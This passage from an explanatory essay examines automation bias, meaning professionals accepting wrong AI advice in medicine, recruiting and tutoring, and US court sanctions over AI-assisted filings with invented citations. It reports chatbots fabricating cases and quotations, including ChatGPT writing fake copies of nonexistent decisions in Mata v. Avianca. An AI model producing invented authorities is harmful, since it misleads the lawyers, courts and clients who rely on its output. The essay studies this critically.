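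In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy describe the same concern in government. Public officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, and ethicists worry that officials will rely on the advice too much because they fear being punished for departing from it. This could happen even if officials are wrong about whom the public would blame.

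In a study of real bail decisions in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to set lenient bail in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expect less blame for a decision that turns out badly if the algorithm recommended it. But they might have acted the same way if they simply thought the recommendation was informative.

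Fear of blame can lead people to use an algorithm or to avoid one. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites one study suggesting that decision-makers may delegate to algorithms to escape blame, and another in which people sometimes preferred human advisers because a human can take the blame. How people appear to others also matters. According to *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a worker who always follows the AI may seem to contribute little, while one who rarely follows it may seem resistant to new technology.

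The direction of accountability's effect probably depends on who is asking for the explanation. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that professionals are sometimes less willing to take advice from an algorithm than from a person, but that this varies greatly with context. They identify the degree of accountability as a key difference between decisions about running a business and decisions about what it reports. A hospital manager who bought an AI system and a juror judging a doctor who used it may want quite different explanations.

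The explanations an organisation requires can affect how often staff accept the AI's answers. If staff must write a reason only when they override the AI, accepting its answer becomes the easier choice. If they must write one only when they accept, they may override good advice to avoid writing a reason. Overriding can also make decisions worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites research in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Tao and colleagues required a reason for either decision, which may be why their students rejected more of the flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones.

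## Tests of professionals doing their own kind of work

Most people in the experiments on pay and accountability were students or online workers. Professionals might catch more AI errors because they know the subject and have learned to take responsibility for what they sign. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors, recruiters and tutors tasks from their own fields, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Experienced doctors often resisted wrong advice better than beginners did, but many still followed it, and some experts rejected good advice.

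### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez, who reviews the experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

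| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms.

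The table compares how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions but has no figures for radiologists working without AI, so some of the drop may come from losing the help of a right suggestion. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences.

Radiologists can also overlook a cancer because the AI did not flag it, which is an omission error. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but this study compared the readers' performance with their own unaided performance.

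Doctors may be as ready to accept wrong advice from a person as from an AI. In the experiment in *Do as AI say*, radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine received accurate or inaccurate advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. Inaccurate advice reduced the accuracy of the radiologists and the other doctors by similar amounts, and the stated source made no difference to accuracy.

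### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

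Doctors who got the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 23 points on the cases where it appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the advice was probably larger.

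The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of these doctors might have missed the same diagnoses on their own. It also doesn't show that the course was useless because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, leaving no untrained group for comparison.

A later trial of similar design suggests that doctors could have caught some of the errors if they had known where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The ratings showed the doctors which recommendations to doubt,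 without adding to their medical knowledge or to what they stood to lose by missing an error.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

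In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these, or about 65%. They kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The task required these doctors to consider the sources, so a simple failure to check doesn't explain why they gave up those answers. A source that seemed to support the AI was also usually a good sign, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors saw such support and on 65.8% of the rest. But Chanda and colleagues did not control which sources looked convincing, and a doctor who had already accepted the AI's answer may have judged its sources more generously.

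The way a model presents its answer may also affect how often experts follow its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 real cases to 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Some worked alone, and the others saw unaltered output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed a plain answer 31% of the time and one with step-by-step reasoning 30% of the time. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time.

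Spitzer and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so differences in expertise are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Differences in GPT-4's errors may explain some of it, because the model was wrong on five of the 20 cases when it gave a plain answer, seven when it gave a list and four when it gave step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate overall than those working alone.

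### Tests with fewer harmful changes

Errors are rarer in some tests that use a model's own mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without an AI model. The model's suggestion was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 readings, a pathologist did worse with the AI because they adopted its wrong answer. That is one harmful reading for every ten wrong suggestions, far fewer than expected from the mammogram experiment.

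Part of the reason may be how the trial counts harm. It doesn't count cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake without the AI, so the 12 readings don't include every wrong suggestion that a pathologist accepted. The lower count is still more useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the AI, because it measures how much harm the AI's errors added.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports an even better result. Doctors diagnosed cases before and after consulting a language model. They kept all 808 of their correct first diagnoses and corrected 435 of the 872 wrong ones. This is less reassuring if the models were seldom wrong about diseases the doctors had already recognised, because the doctors then had few chances to be misled.

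### Doctors who make too little use of good advice

Professionals can also lose accuracy by trusting an AI too little. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators studied hundreds of radiologists, some with access to an AI diagnostic tool. According to Wharton Human AI Research's summary, the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without.

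The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also double-counted evidence that the AI had used too, as in the model by Amin and colleagues, and this made their performance worse when the AI was uncertain.

Sánchez describes a trial with a similar result, in which Goh and colleagues gave complex written cases to 50 doctors, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial from the same year in which doctors improved with AI, but doctors and AI together weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

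Experts may be especially likely to reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision that the AI agreed with, and less likely to correct a mistake after seeing good advice.

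### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If professionals check less when they expect fewer errors, better AI should make them less careful. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right.

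Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told them how accurate their system was. Recruiters first practiced on four applications without AI and eight with their assigned system, and learned after each practice decision whether it was right. They then reviewed 32 applications without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table shows approximate averages for those 32 applications, based on his estimates after adjusting for recruiters' characteristics.

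| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | None | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a clear difference. They did not click on significantly more information, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already opened.

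The evidence that better AI made recruiters less accurate is much weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% systems, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was larger on the ten-point scale, which scores confident right answers higher and confident wrong answers lower, but it was still at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and performance in the first four applications).

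The averages also imply that recruiters with the 85% system accepted wrong advice on roughly 7% of candidates and rejected correct advice on roughly 18%. For those with the 75% system, the figures are about 1% and 23%. The recruiters who expected more errors therefore caught nearly all of them, but they also rejected more correct advice.

Recruiters using the AI that was about 85% accurate were right 74.4% of the time, so they would have done better by following it every time. "Falling asleep" describes the time they spent, but it doesn't explain most of their mistakes. To beat the AI, they needed to be more selective about when to override it.

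The 75% system mostly helped experienced recruiters. Their share of correct decisions was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of experienced recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points. With the nearly perfect system, less experienced recruiters gained more (16.8 points, compared with 10.9 for experienced ones). Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters relying more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it almost never is.

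### Tutors and online workers on the same task

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone took a short course on praising students and then judged whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise. In each set of 20 messages judged with AI help, GPT-4 was right on 16 and wrong on four. The table compares judgements people made without AI with those they made when they saw GPT-4's verdict without an explanation.

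| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong on messages the AI got wrong, working without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong on messages the AI got wrong, seeing its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on messages the AI got right, seeing its verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Chen and colleagues measure overreliance as the share of messages the AI got wrong that participants also got wrong, which was 66% for tutors and 75.5% for online workers. But both groups got about half of these messages wrong without seeing the AI's verdict. A fairer measure of the AI's influence is how much the error rate increased when participants saw the verdict, which was about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online workers.

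Tutors resisted wrong advice better than online workers did, but they also rejected more good advice. In a set of 20 messages, their scepticism led to about 0.4 fewer errors on the four that the AI got wrong and about 1.2 more on the 16 it got right. At those rates, tutors would do better than online workers only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

GPT-4's written explanations of its verdicts made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. They had no significant effect on overall accuracy, and people spent several seconds longer on each message.

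### Knowledge, motivation or time

Experts might resist AI errors because they know more, care more or have more time to look. Most of these studies can't separate these explanations. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists probably knew more than the beginners, but they may also have been more confident or more used to being held accountable for their readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, but this finding has the same problem.

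Chanda and colleagues come closest to ruling out lack of knowledge as the cause, because in 17 cases the doctors in their study had given the right answer without help before abandoning it, though some may have been guessing. Knowledge doesn't explain the gap between tutors and online workers either, because the two groups were about equally accurate without AI. They also spent similar amounts of time on each message. Attitudes to the AI or pride in their own expertise remain possible causes, but the groups also differed in other ways, such as average age, which was 22 for the tutors and 39 for the online workers.

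Dell'Acqua's experiment is the clearest evidence about motivation. Random assignment made the recruiters' skills similar across groups, and everyone could earn the same bonus. The groups differed in the system they worked with and how often they expected it to be wrong. He changed p in the rule p × q × L > c, and the time recruiters spent changed as the rule predicts, at least between the 75% and 85% systems. A shortage of time is an unlikely explanation, because all 44 applications, at 20 to 30 seconds each, would take only 15 to 22 minutes of the hour he had hired them for.

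His experiment does not show what larger stakes would do, because he didn't vary the bonus. *Do as AI say* found that radiologists who identified more strongly with their profession gave more accurate diagnoses, as did those with more years of experience. This hints that professional pride may matter, but it is a correlation, and it did not appear among the doctors from other specialties.

The evidence on time pressure and workload is mixed. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews which found that automation bias is more common under time pressure and also affects highly experienced practitioners. An older experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), found no effect of workload. In it, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for simulated patients, each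 with one dangerous item on the list. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous item in 49% of cases. When the software flagged a safe drug and failed to flag the dangerous one, they missed it in 78%.

Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a built-in drug reference. Neither interrupting the students with another task nor giving them longer drug lists and more complicated patient histories made a significant difference to how often the faulty alerts misled them. This suggests that automation bias doesn't require a heavy workload, although a deadline might have a different effect from an interruption.

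Most of these tests leave out the penalties professionals can face for errors at work. A radiologist who misses a cancer in an experiment harms no patient and faces no lawsuit. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had more at stake than most participants, because his job advertisement mentioned possible future work as well as the bonus. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch said that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but his mammogram experiment did not test this.

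Conditions at work could also make people less careful than in an experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may try unusually hard to be accurate, while a busy teacher working late at night might accept the AI's answer without reading its explanation.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in real breast screening, where radiologists' decisions affected patients. According to Sánchez, it included 105,934 women and compared AI-supported reading with the standard practice of having two people read each mammogram. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. These results depend on both the AI's accuracy and the radiologists' vigilance, so they can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

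## Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers who use AI to write court filings can be penalized for errors they miss, whereas most of those tests had no such penalties. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief has a legal duty to check it. The brief is then read by an opponent, who has reason to look for mistakes, and by a judge, who may describe any invented cases in a public decision. Unchecked AI errors are therefore probably better documented in law than in any other profession, though the record includes only the errors that someone noticed.

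### What a signature certifies

The duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts. According to Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer must sign every motion or other paper, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. By presenting the paper, signers certify that existing law supports its legal arguments or that they have a serious argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

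In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explained that lawyers may use AI for research but must confirm that the cases it cites exist and support the argument. Good faith is no defence, because the test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done. A lawyer who signs a filing can't delegate this duty to a colleague.

The rule formally imposes process accountability, since it concerns the signer's inquiry. In practice, judges seldom ask about the inquiry until someone finds an error, so a lawyer who checks nothing but happens to cite only real cases faces little risk of punishment. Signing can also become a habit. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, writes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the signature means.

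A court that finds a violation may impose only the sanctions needed to deter the lawyer from repeating it and others in a similar position from doing the same. According to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*, federal judges have responded to AI errors with warnings, compulsory courses, fines, referrals to disciplinary bodies and dismissals.

### What the main database counts

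Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used list of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, but it leaves out accusations that no court has addressed.

Many entries come from volunteers. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, which reposts newspaper reporting from November 2025, describes lawyers who set up alerts in legal databases for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and send Charlotin the decisions they find.

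The list has grown quickly. *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted 87 cases on 18 May 2025. A year later there were 1,455. In June, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the list.

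Of the 1,492 US cases at that point, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

Most of the lawyers in these cases work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and identified 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn notes that this is partly because small practices dominate the profession. But these lawyers may also find checking harder, because they have fewer colleagues to share the work and have to pay for legal databases themselves.

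How lawyers are paid may matter too. Pfefferkorn attributed 56% of the cases to the plaintiff's side and 31% to the defendant's. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so an extra hour of checking earns them nothing directly, while a lawyer paid by the hour can usually bill for it. Pfefferkorn did not test this explanation, and plaintiffs' lawyers may just use AI more.

Most of the recorded errors take little effort to find. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescribed cases are harder to spot, so their true share could be much higher than 26%.

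### Several signatures and no check

*Lexos*, a patent case, shows how an error can get past several experienced lawyers who are all personally responsible for it. Five lawyers signed two briefs in the case in July 2025. The lawyer who drafted most of the disputed material had practised for over thirty years. He used ChatGPT twice to find supporting cases, and at one point asked it to write an order in his client's favour as a judge would. One brief contained eleven sets of errors, including an invented case and several quotations that are not in the cited decisions.

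None of the five checked the citations. The lead lawyer and a senior colleague never looked at the briefs. A junior associate corrected typing errors and exhibit numbers, but nobody had asked him to review the law, and the drafter was far senior to him. The local lawyer who filed the briefs received them on the day they were due. He read both in full but didn't check the citations, because none caught his attention.

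That lawyer had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, looked up the case and corrected the reference. He seems to have checked citations when they looked wrong, and ChatGPT's looked complete.

The court publicly admonished all five. It fined the drafter $5,000, the two lawyers who hadn't read the briefs $3,000 each and the local lawyer $1,000, and released the associate from further sanctions. It also revoked the drafter's permission to appear in the case. The fines depended on each person's part in the failure, so having more lawyers sign did not split a single penalty among them.

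In the earlier calculation, two reviewers who each face the full loss still check some of the time, but they know how likely an error is. Here, only the drafter knew that ChatGPT had supplied the citations. Two of the signers argued that their firm's ban on AI gave them no reason to suspect a problem, although the ban didn't apply to a lawyer from another firm. They would have needed a higher estimate of p, the chance of an error, to see a reason to check.

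Reliance on colleagues was even more explicit in an Illinois case, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that the drafter, a partner with eleven years' experience, used ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer did review it, but he didn't think his final review included checking the cases. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000.

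These lawyers knew something about the risk. Their firm of about 440 lawyers required anyone using AI in a brief to review the output meticulously. The drafter and some of her colleagues had also published articles on the dangers of unchecked AI. The drafter told the court she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent cases. Lawyers facing sanctions have reason to plead ignorance, so their explanations are weak evidence of what they knew at the time.

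In a Louisiana case described by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decision, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

### Relying on the other side

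An opponent often has a strong incentive to find errors, because exposing them can discredit the other side's argument. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla recounts that a defendant's lawyer filed a brief in a trademark case on 20 June 2025. Two days later, another defendant's lawyer sent him a list of at least thirteen cited cases that didn't exist and eight real ones that didn't contain the words he had quoted.

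The lawyer who had filed the brief replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up a legal database that cost too much. When the judge ordered him to explain himself, his response attributed a quotation to a decision that doesn't contain it. She warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from checking. Three weeks later he submitted another brief, which cited another case that didn't exist.

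According to the National Law Review (2026), he had put his first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He admitted that he could have used research tools at a bar library, so the difficulty of checking explains only part of his behaviour.

In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client because of the lawyer's filings rather than the merits of the case. This is an externality, since the client bore a loss that the lawyer caused. In October she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had uncovered the fake citations, equal to about 68 hours of work at that lawyer's rate of $575 an hour. She had reduced the fees by 10%, largely because the offender worked alone and had limited means.

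The National Law Review suggests that such awards give opponents a financial reason to look for AI errors. This could make unchecked citations riskier even if fines stayed the same, because opponents would be more likely to catch them. But opponents still have to spend time checking before they know whether they will find any errors or recover the cost.

An opponent may see little point in checking a statement that both sides accept. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a brief cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation to support an undisputed legal standard. The opposing lawyers missed the errors. The appeals court mildly criticised them and admonished the brief's author, but imposed no further penalty.

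A former chief immigration judge who cited fake cases in a brief to the Seventh Circuit said she had copied the passage from another brief. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that the court found her denial of using AI plausible. Given her background, lack of legal experience doesn't explain the mistake. If her account is right, lawyers who never used a chatbot can still pick up invented citations by copying from other briefs.

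Sometimes both sides file fake citations. In a Mississippi case reported by The Straits Times, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 for AI-assisted briefs and barred two of them from her district for two years. The ABA Journal notes that some courts have begun to fault lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations. A member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee told the magazine that sanctioning people whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope".

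### People arguing their own cases

People who represent themselves may lose a home, a job claim or custody of a child, and no employer or client shares the loss. Yet they account for 59% of the US cases in the October count.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites decisions in which courts observed that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Higher penalties would not provide that access or knowledge. A person who doesn't know that the output could be wrong has no reason to check it, and someone who does know may still struggle to recognise a misdescribed precedent.

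Self-represented people appear to use AI widely. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal complaints that they wrote without a standard form. The share flagged as AI-written by its detection method was 13.9 percentage points higher after generative AI became available than before. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities but were more likely to be dismissed. They also came more often from first-time filers, who cannot have learned from an earlier sanction.

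### Do sanctions deter?

In the best-known early sanction, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six invented cases. When challenged, the lawyers had defended the cases and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Rodriguez (2026) writes that the decision was supposed to deter others, but that federal courts have since seen an alarming rise in fictitious AI material.

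Some judges have drawn the same conclusion from the numbers. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

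The lawyer in *Fletcher* almost certainly knew that lawyers could be sanctioned, because she was appealing about $33,000 in sanctions that a lower court had imposed on a colleague and his firm for failing to investigate a client's claims. Her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations, some of them about when courts may impose sanctions under Rule 11. The appeals court fined her $2,500.

Robert Freund, a lawyer who reports cases to Charlotin, told reporters that penalties "are not having a deterrent effect" because the filings continue. But penalties could prevent many bad filings even if the total still rises. Measuring their effect would require knowing how many such filings lawyers would have made without them.

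Rising AI use could account for much of the increase. At the pace up to early October, there would be a little over twice as many US cases involving lawyers in 2026 as in 2025. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs in 2026, and courts recorded the same share of the bad ones, then the share of AI-assisted briefs that were bad would have fallen by about a quarter. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the number of AI-assisted briefs.

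Courts have probably also become better at finding errors. Judges now know what to look for, volunteers search for decisions, and Charlotin has built a tool that checks references. Each of these can raise the recorded total even if lawyers' behaviour hasn't changed.

Many errors still never reach the list. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three likely reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. A change in any of these factors would change the count.

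Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research that found the number of court cases worldwide involving AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The running total kept rising because it includes every earlier case. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reported that one public tracker listed 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026.

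Sanctions may have contributed to the fall, but so may better research tools or automatic citation checks. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about a familiar problem. If recent decisions take months to reach a database, some of the fall could disappear as people add them. *Commit or Abstain?* cites research that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.1. This is one reason to doubt that better models explain the whole fall.

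### Repeat offences and apologies

Following lawyers after a sanction would give better evidence than counting cases. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample and together account for 12 of the 114 cases. Four appeared twice, and one appeared four times in 30 days. But her analysis doesn't separate filings made after a lawyer's first sanction from those made before it. The four decisions in 30 days could all concern filings the lawyer made before he was first sanctioned.

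The lawyer in *Flycatcher* filed another invented citation after being warned, which is clearer evidence that a warning can fail. Another court had also sanctioned the drafter in the Illinois case, over a motion with at least twelve invalid citations. These examples show that some lawyers repeat the mistake, but the database does not record whether other lawyers checked everything after being sanctioned once.

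No study appears to have measured whether larger sanctions lead to fewer repeat offences. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* lists this among the questions that courts can't answer without central records, and proposes that the judiciary publish totals of the AI-related sanctions it imposes.

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026), the main statistical study, covers what lawyers do after someone finds the error. It reviews 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Nearly every case with a highly significant error ended in serious consequences. Such consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error, and more common when they gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated it.

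Lawyers who confess quickly may differ in other ways from those who don't, so confession may not fully explain their milder outcomes. If it does, leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct the record, which helps courts and opponents. But it also lowers the expected penalty for not checking citations, at least for lawyers willing to apologise.

### Fines compared with the time saved

Most recorded fines are small by the standards of legal work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a 2025 decision in which a judge found that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, or 27%. The median amount, including awards of the other side's fees, was $3,000.

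A few penalties are far larger. The highest in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeals court that imposed $15,000 on each lawyer, in addition to more than $30,000 in the other side's fees and double costs.

To compare these sums with the time saved, suppose a brief cites 60 cases, as the one in *Flycatcher* did. Searching for all 60 by name takes about an hour at one minute each. Finding and reading the relevant passages takes about five hours at five minutes per case, the students' pace in the *HalluHard* study. At $575 an hour, the search costs $575 and the fuller check costs $2,875, which is close to the median penalty for being caught.

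Whether the fine makes either check worthwhile depends on the chance of paying it, which no one has measured. The cases suggest that detection is inconsistent. In *Flycatcher*, the opponent took two days to find at least thirteen of the fourteen invented cases that the court eventually counted. In the Illinois case, the opponent at first pointed out one invented case. After a hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers identified fourteen instances in which a cited case did not support the claim, as well as hallucinations in two earlier filings.

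Suppose that half of unchecked AI-assisted briefs contain a serious error and that half of those errors lead to a court decision. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 25% chance of appearing in such a decision. If checking removes this risk completely, the search is worthwhile when the average loss from a decision exceeds $2,300 ($575 ÷ 0.25). The five-hour check is worthwhile, compared with no check, when that loss exceeds $11,500.

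Fines alone are unlikely to reach these amounts. According to Legal Reader, recorded penalties had passed $1.15 million, while the database listed 1,100 US cases for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The average is roughly $1,000 per case, but this includes self-represented people, who may pay less than lawyers. If the chance of an error or of discovery is below one half, the loss needed to justify checking is even higher.

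But a lawyer can lose more than the fine. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. The court in *Lexos* required the drafter to report himself to his licensing authorities. A lawyer can also lose clients after a public decision, and a client whose case ends in default may sue. For most lawyers these losses probably exceed $11,500, which would make even the full check worthwhile under the assumptions above.

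If so, raising the median fine from $3,000 to $6,000 would barely change the calculation. Lawyers who skip checks may underestimate the chance of an error, expect a colleague to look, or not be calculating at all. A larger fine would not have reminded the drafter in *Lexos* to check. He said he had meant to do it before filing but failed to, either because he thought he already had or because he was distracted by the serious illness of his mother and aunt.

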